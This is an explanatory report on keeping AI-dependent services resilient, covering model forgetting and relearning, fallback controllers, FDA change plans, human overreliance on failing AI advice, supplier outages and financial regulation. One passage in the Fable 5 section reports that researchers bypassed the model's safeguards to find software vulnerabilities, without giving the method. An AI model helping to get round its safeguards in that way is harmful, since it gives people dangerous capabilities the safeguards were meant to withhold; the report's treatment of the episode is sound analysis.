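*Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, by Rimawi and colleagues, shows how a repair can disrupt a system that has forgotten what it knew before the fault. The robot at the conveyor belt sorted objects by colour and asked a person for help when its confidence was below 0.40. Its performance score was the share of the last five objects that it sorted without help. After losing its lights, the robot recovered by relearning the colours in the dark. When the researchers turned the lights back on, its score fell to zero again, and it had to relearn what it had known at the start.

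The system recovered both times, but by a low standard. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest score in the first steady period, which was 0.40, so handling two of the last five objects without help counted as acceptable. A person had to step in 44 times during the 82 objects of the disruption and first recovery. The experiment was a single run in a laboratory.

Rimawi's dissertation, *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the work with four experiments on the real robot and more than 800 simulated ones for each recovery policy. Repeated disruptions again caused forgetting. Software agents that chose the recovery actions shortened recovery and reduced the need for human help compared with the robot's own policy. An agent that used reinforcement learning did best. The extra computing increased carbon emissions, but running the software in containers, which share a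 machine's resources, halved them compared with the ordinary setup.

A saved copy of the robot's original model would probably have prevented most of the second fall, because the original lighting had returned. The bank should likewise keep the model it used before the thieves switched methods, and keep examples of old kinds of fraud in its training data. Otherwise thieves could return to their old method as soon as the bank's model had learned the new one.

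Relearning needs care because it can cause forgetting, but not relearning can be worse. Koenig and colleagues compared four gas-sensor classifiers, three of them from a study by Gheibi and Weyns in which the sensors deteriorated over time. Of these three, one never changed, one learned from the previous batch of data, and one ran inside a "lifelong learning loop" that managed its adaptation. Koenig and colleagues added the fourth, a different type of classifier inside the same loop. The classifier that never changed got worse over time, while the other three stayed above 80% accuracy until near the end.

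The two classifiers inside the loop performed about equally well, which suggests that the choice of learning algorithm mattered less than having a process for adapting it. Near the end, however, even the adapting classifiers fell below 80%, so a bank with a good retraining process still needs a fallback.

### Shifts too severe to learn from

Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that learning can cope with very rare events. Most training methods minimise the average loss, where "loss" means a numerical penalty for errors:

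R(θ) = ∫ L(ω, θ) P(dω)

Here θ is the model's parameters, ω is a situation, L is the penalty in that situation, and P gives the probabilities. Matthiesen and colleagues prove that as the probability of a set of situations approaches zero, so does its contribution to this average. A disaster with a probability of one in a million and a penalty of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average, so training does little to prepare the model for it.

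Designers can give a rare event more weight if they know about it and have examples. They can't do this for an event nobody has imagined, so Matthiesen and colleagues see learning during operation as the only viable option among statistical methods. They cite research in which two widely used reinforcement learning methods, Deep Q-Network and Proximal Policy Optimization, could not adapt to severe changes in their environment. Adding a strategy that detects a change and responds by exploring more helped Proximal Policy Optimization cope.

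That finding fits how such systems learn. Once a learner settles on a successful strategy, it may rarely try anything else, so it gets little information about what would work after the change. More exploration provides that information but means trying actions that may fail. In a car or a power grid, such exploration could be allowed only behind a guard, which was the original purpose of the Simplex architecture.

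The argument is less worrying for the bank, because thieves change their methods often enough that the bank can prepare for new ones, even if it can't predict the details. A mobile network that loses half its masts in an earthquake is a better example of what Matthiesen and colleagues mean.

### Returning the model to service

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* requires a minimum "dwell time" under the safe controller so that the machine stabilizes first. Without this, a machine near the edge of the safe region could switch between controllers many times a second.

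The bank needs evidence as well as time, since waiting doesn't repair a model. It could set these conditions:

1. The repaired model catches at least 85.5% of recent confirmed frauds that staff kept out of its training data, and still catches the old kinds.
2. It wrongly blocks no more honest payments than the old model did.
3. It has run silently alongside the fallback for at least a day without unexplained disagreements.
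4. The fallback is ready for immediate use, and a named person has the authority to switch to it.

Checking the first condition takes a lot of confirmed frauds. If the model catches 18 out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. If it catches 180 out of 200, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is above 85.5%. Staff would need about 55 hours to find 200 frauds among the payments that the rules flag. They would also need some frauds that the rules miss, since a model might learn only what the rules already cover.

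Staying on the fallback as a precaution means missing about 530 more frauds a day than with a healthy model. The bank can reduce this number by returning the model in stages. If the fallback catches 63.5% of frauds and the bank sends a quarter of its payments to the repaired model, the overall catch rate stays just above the 60% floor even if the repair has failed and the model still catches only 50%.

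After the return, the bank should keep checking for early signs of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "safety performance indicators", which test minor claims that support a major one. For a car that must never hit a pedestrian, an indicator could be how often it passes within a metre of one. For the bank, it could be how often the model approves payments that the most accurate rules would block.

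### Approving relearning in advance

Relearning also creates a legal problem where a regulator must approve each product before it is sold. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require a new submission. This makes it hard to relearn quickly, even when a device is getting worse and its manufacturer knows how to fix it.

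A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes before they happen. Congress authorised such plans in 2022. The FDA set out detailed recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
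- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain tumour-detection software to work with a new scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one. Under the 2024 guidance, test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass by fitting the model to a few familiar hospitals.

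The FDA's approval covers only what the plan describes. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that manufacturers must follow the plan exactly. Under the 2024 guidance, departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. A plan therefore helps with foreseeable disturbances, such as new scanners or gradual drift. After an unforeseen disturbance, the manufacturer may have to make a new submission while doctors use a fallback.

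Most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) from 2023 to 2025, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. This may be partly because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024.

A bank could write the same kind of plan. It might let the fraud team change the model's parameters and blocking threshold, but not the performance floor or the test data. If a repaired model passed the agreed tests, the team could release it on the seventh day without waiting for a committee. If it failed, the bank would stay on the fallback, even if managers pressed for the model's return.

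## Preparing people for events nobody planned for

A change plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and the bank's written rules and warning signs have the same limit. If thieves find a method that gets past both the model and the rules, the bank's staff will have to work out a response while money is leaving customers' accounts.

Resilience engineers such as Erik Hollnagel and David Woods study what an organisation can do beforehand to help them.

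### Stretching past the edge of the design

Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorts the technical uses of the word into four groups. The bank can illustrate each of them:

- Rebound is a return to normal after a shock. The bank rebounds when its retrained model catches 90% of fraud again.
- Robustness is the ability to withstand a disturbance, as when the model keeps catching fraud through the December rush.
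- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when events pass the edge of what the designers prepared for. The bank has it if staff can limit a fraud that defeats both the model and the rules.
- Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting as conditions change over the years. The bank has it if it will still have the people, data and suppliers to deal with thieves ten years from now.

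Improving one kind of resilience can harm another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder.

Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to keep meeting its most important goals when events push it past its boundaries, by drawing on new resources, relationships and priorities. After a train crash, for example, a hospital can call in off-duty staff and postpone routine treatment. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines it as the opposite of brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance beyond those boundaries. Every system has boundaries because resources are finite and conditions change. Nobody knows exactly where they are, and people tend to overestimate how much their system can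 handle.

A model trained on past data can do almost none of this. The bank's model has a fixed set of inputs and two possible answers. It cannot phone a customer, ask other banks whether they have seen the same trick, or decide that stopping large thefts matters more today than approving small payments promptly. It may also give no warning that it has reached its boundary. Retraining can move the boundary, but only after somebody collects examples of the surprise. AI agents that can search for information and use software tools have more room to improvise, but their improvisation can itself become a disturbance.

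People usually make up for what the design lacks. In a lecture, Woods calls it an empirical finding that systems are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, but fail less often than they otherwise would because people adapt. Managers who see few failures may credit the model and cut the staff who were preventing more.

### Four potentials around a learned component

Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, breaks an organisation's resilience into four abilities, which Hollnagel (2022) calls "systemic potentials". The organisation must respond to what is happening, monitor what may soon affect its work, learn from what has happened, and anticipate developments further ahead. The right balance depends on the work, and a fire brigade, for example, needs to respond more than anticipate. But Hollnagel thinks that every organisation needs some of each ability and that very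 few make a serious effort to anticipate.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) points out that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the most senior person on duty at the bank may be a junior analyst. The bank should let that analyst switch off the model or hold large transfers without first reaching a manager. It should also accept some false alarms, because an analyst who is reprimanded for one will wait longer next time.

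Monitoring has to rely on signs that appear before the harm does. Hollnagel warns that people who don't understand how their organisation works will pick signs that coincide with trouble only by chance. *The Systemic Potentials Management*, a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, is about "weak signals", which experienced staff learn to notice although no procedure lists them. For example, a fraud analyst might notice that three victims mentioned a call from the same delivery company. The white paper suggests that people can keep events together in mind for only two or three hours, so they easily miss patterns that develop over weeks. The bank could keep a shared log in which staff note anything odd, without having to prove that it matters, and have somebody read it weekly.

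Learning is hard if the bank studies only its disasters, because they are rare and differ from one another. Hollnagel recommends also learning from near misses and from work that goes well, which are both far more common. Suppose an analyst notices, minutes before a release, that a new model has the wrong blocking threshold. Nobody loses any money, so a record of losses would not include the event. The bank should still find out why the analyst checked, and whether anyone else would have. It can also watch reviewers on an ordinary day to see when they overrule the model. If they do so often, the model may be failing in some way or creating needless work. Hollnagel judges learning by whether behaviour changes afterwards, so writing a report that nobody acts on would not count.

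Anticipation takes time away from daily work. Someone at the bank should ask how a new instant-payment service would affect fraud, or what would happen if half the fraud team left. The bank can also practise running without its model. Woods describes operators of large computing services who accept small failures even during important periods, because small failures teach staff how to handle bigger ones. The full set of written rules blocks about 3,000 honest payments a day, compared with the model's 1,000. If the bank used only the rules for one hour on an ordinary day, it would block about 83 more honest payments and miss about 21 more frauds. Some exercises should disable both the model and the rules, using past payments so that no customer suffers.

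Woods (2018) lists similar capacities but also includes synchronising the work of different groups. Without this, groups can undo each other's work while meeting their own targets. For example, the fraud team might tighten its rules during an attack while customer service, under pressure to shorten its queues, releases blocked payments in bulk.

### Running out of people

Woods considers the risk of saturation the main thing to measure. A team is saturated when current demands use up all its capacity to respond. It may look highly efficient just before that point, because nobody is idle.

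Suppose the bank employs 15 people to review payments that customers say it wrongly blocked. Each review takes five minutes, so one person can do about 80 a day and the team can do 1,200. That is enough for an ordinary day, when about 1,000 cases arrive. During an attack, the bank's requirement allows it to block up to about 2,000 honest payments a day. At that rate, the team falls behind by 800 cases a day, and after six days on the fallback, 4,800 customers are waiting.

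When the repaired model returns, the team can clear only 200 old cases a day, so the backlog lasts another 24 days. If a second attack came in that time, the team would have no spare capacity to handle it. With five more reviewers, the backlog would reach only 2,400 and clear in four days. These figures are optimistic, because the same staff may also have to audit payments and phone customers to collect examples of the new fraud.

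Waymo's driverless taxis rely on remote staff for help with problems the cars can't solve. There are fewer staff than cars, which normally works because few cars need help at once. In December 2025, power outages in San Francisco stalled many of the cars. *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering*, the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine, cites this as a reason to consider surge staffing. Staffing for average demand is inadequate when one event can make many copies of the same AI need help at once.

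### Losing the skill that a failure calls for

Extra staff help only if they can do the work without the model, and automation can erode that ability. Suppose the bank's reviewers see only payments that the model has blocked, along with its fraud score. They get plenty of practice at deciding whether the model was too strict, but none at finding fraud among payments it approved, which they will have to do when the model fails. Experienced analysts get out of practice, and new ones may never learn the skill. The written rules also become outdated, because updating them takes people who know how fraud works.

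AI can also help people learn. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond interpret this as evidence of faster learning, though part of the gain could also depend on having the assistant at hand. The most skilled agents' work declined slightly in quality.

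Liu and colleagues recommend giving less experienced workers some tasks without AI, to show whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill. The bank could have each reviewer judge 50 old payments every three months without seeing the model's scores. This would take about four hours, and if reviewers' results fell, the bank would have time to retrain them before it needed their skills.

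### What happened when AI advice got worse

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,074 people in total. In the most relevant one, participants completed 30 trials in which they chose a chess move, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th trial, through no fault of the participants.

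In the ten trials before the fall, this group's final choice was a good move 69.6% of the time. That dropped to 20.8% in the next five trials, close to what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, and rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so the participants could still play as well as before. Their area ratio over the ten trials after the fall, calculated much like R for the bank, was 0.385. Of the 48 people who had played well enough beforehand for a personal comparison, only about four got back to 90% of their earlier level.

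Ten trials are too few to show how far people would eventually have recovered. The fall was also extreme. A smaller one would do less damage per decision, but people might take longer to notice it.

Three other experiments did not change the AI's quality over time. They mixed wrong suggestions with good ones and recorded people's answers before and after they saw them:

| Task | Participants | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after wrong advice |
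|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51% | 34% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 223, with 15.5 years' dermatology experience on average | 51% | 44% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47% | 46% |

Teaching the bank's staff to distrust the model could lead them to reject good advice. In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A reviewer who ignored every score would not be misled by the model's failures, but would also get no benefit from it on ordinary days.

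In the fifth experiment, on logical reasoning, a tutorial helped participants judge their own performance more accurately but had no detectable effect on their answers when the AI was wrong. The estimated change was −1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from −8.9 to +6.0, so the tutorial could still have helped a little. Changing the interface may work better. In an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca and others, which Liu and colleagues describe, designs that made users think harder about a recommendation reduced overreliance, although users liked them less.

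Liu also proposes a "Resilience Stress Test" for future experiments. Researchers would fix in advance the task, how far the AI's quality would fall and the measurement period, then compare how well people using different interfaces coped with the fall. The results so far come from data Liu had already examined while developing the measures, so they support the test less strongly than a new experiment would.

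### A tired human in a simulated minefield

In INCOSE's June issue, Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber study "human-AI architectures", which are ways of dividing a task between people and AI. Their example is a vehicle that has to cross a minefield. They combined seven ways of deciding whether a road is clear with three ways of choosing a detour, and simulated all 21 combinations, with 5,000 runs for each environment.

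No people took part in the study. Singh and Szajnfarber assumed that the human would be more accurate than the AI on most terrain and less affected by changes in terrain. On rocky ground, for instance, they set the human's accuracy at 70–85% and the AI's at 55–75%. They also assumed that the human would tire, so each decision lowered the bottom of the human's range by 0.3 percentage points and the top by 0.2, up to a limit.

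On bigger maps, the architectures in which a human made or approved every decision ran into more mines, while the AI working alone was hardly affected. This follows largely from the simulation's assumptions about fatigue. On grassland, the middle of the human's range starts at 80% and falls by a quarter of a percentage point per decision, so after 40 decisions it matches the AI's 70%. Because this rate of decline is assumed, the simulation does not measure how fast real operators tire.

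The results for changing terrain are more informative because they are harder to guess from the inputs. One of the steadiest arrangements was for the human to decide and consult the AI when unsure. The reverse, in which the AI decides and passes doubtful cases to a human, was among the least steady. A bank might well choose the second arrangement, since it saves the most labour. It could do even worse in practice than in the simulation, where the AI's confidence always matched its accuracy and a human was always free to help. A real model can be confident when it is wrong, and it then won't pass the case to a human.

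Singh and Szajnfarber also found that the steadiest architectures were not the fastest or safest on every terrain. They suggest switching architectures when conditions change, which should be easier than changing the model, but acknowledge that there is little research on how readily people can do this. Experiments with real people give mixed results on human-AI teamwork in general. In one they cite, an AI alone detected fake reviews better than a human-AI team did, but the team identified birds better than either the human or the AI alone.

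### Can a contract specify adaptive capacity?

The bank's requirement specifies how far performance may fall when fraud methods change and how quickly it must recover. Resilience engineers doubt that such requirements can capture what people need in a surprise. According to EUROCONTROL's white paper, nobody can completely specify which signals are necessary and sufficient, so people at every level have to rely partly on experience. Woods argues that a surprise is more than an improbable event because it reveals that people misunderstood their system, and a list of scenarios based on that understanding would be wrong too.

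A test engineer can object that a buyer cannot require a quality, or reject a system for lacking it, unless it is written down. If a supplier promises "adaptive capacity" and the system then collapses, the two sides have no agreed way to decide whether the supplier delivered it. Systems engineers have tried to describe even this part of resilience in advance. Schuh (2025), in *INSIGHT Volume 28, Issue 1 April 2025*, summarises one article that describes resilience as seven states with 28 transitions between them, and another about preparing for the unforeseeable. Liu's work supports the test engineer on one point, which is that a score for human resilience means little without the task, the baseline, the fall in the AI's quality and the measurement period.

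The resilience engineers are right that the bank can't specify its response to a fraud that nobody has imagined. But it can specify much of what staff would need in order to find one:

1. At any hour, somebody on duty can switch off the model or hold payments within 15 minutes.
2. The bank can review 2,000 blocked payments a day for ten days, which takes 25 reviewers.
3. Twice a year, outsiders devise a disturbance that staff do not know in advance, and record how long it takes to contain.

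A tester can check all of these, and FAIREST also includes the operator's readiness in what to test. Writing them into the requirements also helps protect them from cuts. Woods observes that organisations under pressure to produce can unknowingly undermine what makes them adaptable. Ten spare reviewers look like waste on a quiet day, and a manager looking for savings will find it easier to cut them if no requirement mentions them. Woods's own account of how organisations become brittle is therefore a good argument for specifying some of this capacity.

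Specifying these requirements has its own risks. Managers may give the spare reviewers permanent work, and the bank would then still employ 25 people but have no slack. Staff may learn what kinds of surprises the outsiders tend to devise. A good result in one exercise is only weak evidence that staff would handle a different surprise well. The bank should treat these requirements as a minimum and let staff depart from the written procedure when it clearly doesn't fit.

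A more basic objection is that resilience engineering explains success only after the fact. Woods says the key evidence comes from case studies of organisations that adapted and others that failed. If a researcher calls a hospital gracefully extensible because it coped, the label doesn't explain why it coped. One of his definitions is nearly circular in the same way, since it describes brittleness as insufficient graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid has a related weakness. People who know the organisation well rate each of the four abilities from "excellent" to "missing", and they may be too generous. *RAG*, a chapter on the grid in the book *Safety-II in Practice*, concedes that an organisation will not always realise its potentials when it needs them. Without a prediction made in advance, a defender of the grid could explain away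 any failure by a highly rated organisation.

These ideas can be tested, although the objection is fair for much of the evidence. The idea of saturation lets researchers predict, before the event, that a team with capacity for 200 extra cases a day will fall behind when 1,000 arrive. Researchers could test the grid in a similar way by rating several fraud teams and then giving them all the same unannounced disturbance. If the highly rated teams recovered no faster than the others, the ratings would be of little use for deciding where to spend money.

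## Keeping the service running when a supplied model changes or disappears

The bank can retrain its fraud model, save old versions and decide when a new one enters service. An organisation that rents a model can do none of this, because it only sends text or data to a supplier's servers and gets an answer back. It also cannot inspect the model's parameters. Some suppliers offer fixed, dated versions, but they decide when to retire them. A fixed version also doesn't protect customers from faults in the servers that run it, such as those Anthropic had in August 2025.

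Suppose the bank rents a language model to prepare a file on each payment that customers say the bank wrongly blocked. Staff tested the model on 400 old cases, and 95% of the files were correct. If the supplier updated the model, that result would no longer apply, even though nobody at the bank had changed any code.

The bank should prepare for four different events:

- In an outage, the service returns errors or nothing at all. The bank notices quickly, and the service usually comes back within hours.
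- In a silent change, the supplier alters the model or the software around it, which can cause silent degradation.
- In a withdrawal, the supplier stops offering the model, by choice or because a government orders it to. It may never come back.
- In a shared failure, one fault affects many organisations at once, because they use the same supplier or because their suppliers use the same cloud company.

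The bank can detect a silent change more easily than a new kind of fraud, because the correct answers to the old cases haven't changed. Staff can run the 400 cases again every night. Chance moves a score of 95% by only about two points either way, so a fall to 90% would stand out. Staff should compare scores rather than individual answers, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The test would not reveal a change in the complaints themselves, because the old cases don't include it.

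### What suppliers' outage records show

Mishra and colleagues counted about 90 failures on OpenAI's status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024, or one every two days across all its products. They attributed 42 to code and software, 23 to computing and 14 to models, but they had to infer the causes and call their analysis subjective. Two studies of suppliers' internal incidents also found causes other than the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. It recommends more automatic failover, which switches to a working copy without waiting for a person.

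*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed history of outages and incidents. It covers public records for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. Half of the incidents ended within about an hour and more than 90% within ten hours, but 6–8% lasted over a day. Incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, when many customers are at work.

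During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, OpenAI took 2 hours 43 minutes to find the cause and ten minutes to release a fix. User reports had started to rise about 26 minutes before the official start time. Customers should therefore measure their own error rates and not wait for the status page. They also shouldn't expect an explanation afterwards, since only about 6% of the incident reports included one.

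More recent figures come from status pages published by OpenAI (2026), for December 2025 to March 2026, and by Anthropic (2026), for the 90 days to 10 June 2026. A later Anthropic page covers the 90 days to 26 August, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives OpenAI's figures for the 90 days to early September. The table shows them beside the averages from Chu and colleagues, with the equivalent downtime in 90 days:

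| Service | Up to August 2024 | Earlier 2026 figure | Later 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.66% (7.3 hours) | 99.91% (1.9 hours) | 99.64% (7.8 hours) |
| OpenAI's interface for programs | 99.82% (3.9 hours) | 99.99% (0.2 hours) | 99.94% (1.3 hours) |
| Claude's website | 99.84% (3.5 hours) | 98.82% (25.5 hours) | 99.36% (13.8 hours) |
| Anthropic's interface for programs | 99.92% (1.7 hours) | 99.17% (17.9 hours) | 99.46% (11.7 hours) |

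These figures are averages over many models and customers, and they don't measure whether the answers were right. OpenAI counts an hour of partial outage as 30% of an hour of full outage, so a customer that loses the service for ten hours in a partial outage may see only three hours of downtime recorded.

User reports suggest a steeper decline. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the analytics company Ookla counted six days of serious disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes the rise to rapid growth, cloud failures and more complex automated work. The trend in user reports probably overstates the trend in failures, because Ookla counted a day as disrupted when reports exceeded ten times the service's own median, and a fast-growing service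 can pass that mark more easily.

### When several suppliers fail at once

Chu and colleagues report no correlation between outages at different suppliers and suggest using one supplier as a backup for another. But in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days and on 24% of the days when Claude had one (7 of 29). The sample is small and both services fail more on weekdays, so the difference neither proves nor rules out a common cause.

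On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble within a few hours. OpenAI's incident and the longer of Anthropic's two overlapped for 78 minutes, based on the times in Notebookcheck. If the two companies' failures were independent, their reported uptimes would imply less than three minutes of overlap in 90 days. The comparison is rough because a logged incident may affect only some users. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Microsoft's public history had no entry for a problem there, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause.

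Customers can rarely see which other companies a supplier depends on until something breaks. For example, Anthropic (2026) recorded that its connection to Microsoft 365 returned errors for nearly 25 hours on 12 and 13 November because of a fault at Microsoft. A customer that had checked only Anthropic's servers would have missed this risk.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the same account in *AI Company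 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that this didn't justify a recall, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Regardless of who was right, customers lost access to the model, and they could not have predicted this by testing it.

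Anthropic also changed Fable 5 before bringing it back, adding a classifier (a smaller model that screens requests) to block the technique in the report. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days therefore needed to test it again.

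Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the simplest fallback was an older model from the same supplier. This works when a supplier withdraws one model, but much less well in an outage, because Chu and colleagues found that when one Anthropic service failed, each of the others usually failed on the same day.

Anthropic reported 99.46% uptime for its interface over the 90 days to 26 August, which allows for less than 12 hours of downtime. The suspension fell entirely within that period and made Fable 5 unavailable for more than 430 hours, so the uptime figure evidently doesn't count a withdrawn model as downtime. A contract that promises only 99.5% uptime might offer no remedy for a withdrawal.

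### What British and EU financial rules require

Financial regulators already require firms to plan for losing a supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap*, by Jonathan Shelby of Oxford University, explains how their rules apply to AI. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require each firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance (the most disruption it could tolerate) for each. The firm must map the resources that each service depends on and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If a service depends on an AI model, the firm must include the model in the map and the scenarios.

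The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Shelby interprets the act as treating an AI system that supports a financial service as information technology, so the firm must manage the system's risks, test its resilience, report incidents and oversee its supplier.

These duties differ from those in rules about trustworthy AI, such as the EU AI Act, which concern whether a system is safe, fair, transparent and well documented. A model that meets all those standards could still disappear, and a lender with an excellent fallback can keep its service running while its model treats applicants unfairly. A firm therefore needs to check that it meets both sets of duties. Shelby observes that different departments usually handle the two sets and rarely share records.

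Regulators have also begun to oversee some suppliers directly. Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, can designate suppliers as "critical third parties" if their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designations of the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026). The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* adds BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, in November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, and regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system.

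Designation doesn't relieve a bank of its own duties. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that firms remain responsible for checking suppliers and planning for their failure. Suppliers and other third parties accounted for 27% of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

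### Shelby's five steps

Shelby proposes extending these existing duties to AI instead of setting up a separate process. The first step is to list every AI component that each important service relies on. Firms often miss some because they come inside purchased products or because a team connected them without telling anyone.

In the second step, the firm rates each component for criticality and substitutability. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or written rules, and stay within its tolerance. Otherwise it is irreducible. These ratings give four tiers:

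| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and check that no critical service comes to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

The third step extends impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as downtime, as the bank did with its floor, and requires a way to detect them. The fourth requires a fallback that the firm can actually use. Shelby holds that a documented fallback is not a control unless the firm has staff for it, maintains their skills and practises using it. The fifth step considers together all the uses that depend on one supplier, because several minor uses can together be critical.

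In one of Shelby's three cases, which resembles the invented bank, a firm replaces the written rules that monitor its payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the rules and has no other way to monitor payments, the model is in Tier 1. The firm should then seek assurances from the supplier, watch for silent degradation and consider maintaining a set of rules again.

Suppose a supplier had provided the bank's fraud model and then withdrew it. The bank kept its rules, and these alone would keep it above its floor, but they would break its limit on blocked honest payments. The bank also couldn't add a few accurate rules to the model, because the model would be gone. The model therefore belongs in Tier 1 until the bank improves its rules or accepts a higher limit in emergencies. An analyst who considered only theft would put it in Tier 2.

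This shows that the steps can uncover a problem, but it isn't evidence that firms that follow them cope better. Shelby reports no trial and describes his cases as stylised. He also acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative, so two analysts could put the same model in different tiers. His table of tiers leaves out components that are degradable but not critical. He notes that the third step is hardest for rented models, because the customer can't see inside them and the version may change without notice. A nightly test on old cases partly solves this problem.

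The Fable 5 suspension would have been a good test of the framework. Researchers could have asked firms how they had rated the model beforehand and whether their services stayed within tolerance once it was suspended. If firms with a rehearsed fallback had done no better than the rest, that would suggest the fourth step has little practical benefit. Until somebody collects such evidence, the framework is most useful as a checklist, and a firm with little time should start by rehearsing the fallback for its most critical service.

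### Preparing a second supplier

Shelby advises firms to put a layer of software between their applications and any one model, so that they can change suppliers without rewriting everything. This layer lets them send a request to another supplier's model, but it doesn't ensure that the answer will be usable. The bank has to prepare three things in advance.

The bank has to adapt its prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, because a second model given the same prompt may leave out a field or arrange the file in a way that the bank's software can't read. It also has to repeat its tests, because the 95% score was measured on the first model. It has to arrange permissions, including accounts, spending limits, access to internal records and legal approval to send customers' data to another company. If the model can take actions as well as write, the bank needs to check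 how the new one uses that ability.

If this work takes ten working days, a second contract would not help in a typical outage, which lasts about an hour, unless the bank had prepared in advance. If the bank had started the work on the Monday after Fable 5 disappeared, it would have had a replacement for only the last few days of the suspension.

The bank could keep the second supplier ready by sending it 50 of the 1,000 cases that arrive on an ordinary day. Staff would learn within a day if a prompt or an account had stopped working, and after eight days they would have 400 new cases for comparison. The bank would have to maintain two sets of prompts and let a second company hold its customers' data.

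Even a well-prepared second supplier can fail at the same time as the first, or run short of capacity when other customers switch to it too. A second supplier also protects better against missing answers than wrong ones, because different models often make the same mistakes. Notebookcheck suggests keeping a smaller model on one's own hardware. It would be less capable, but no supplier could change or withdraw it, and it might be good enough to prepare case files.

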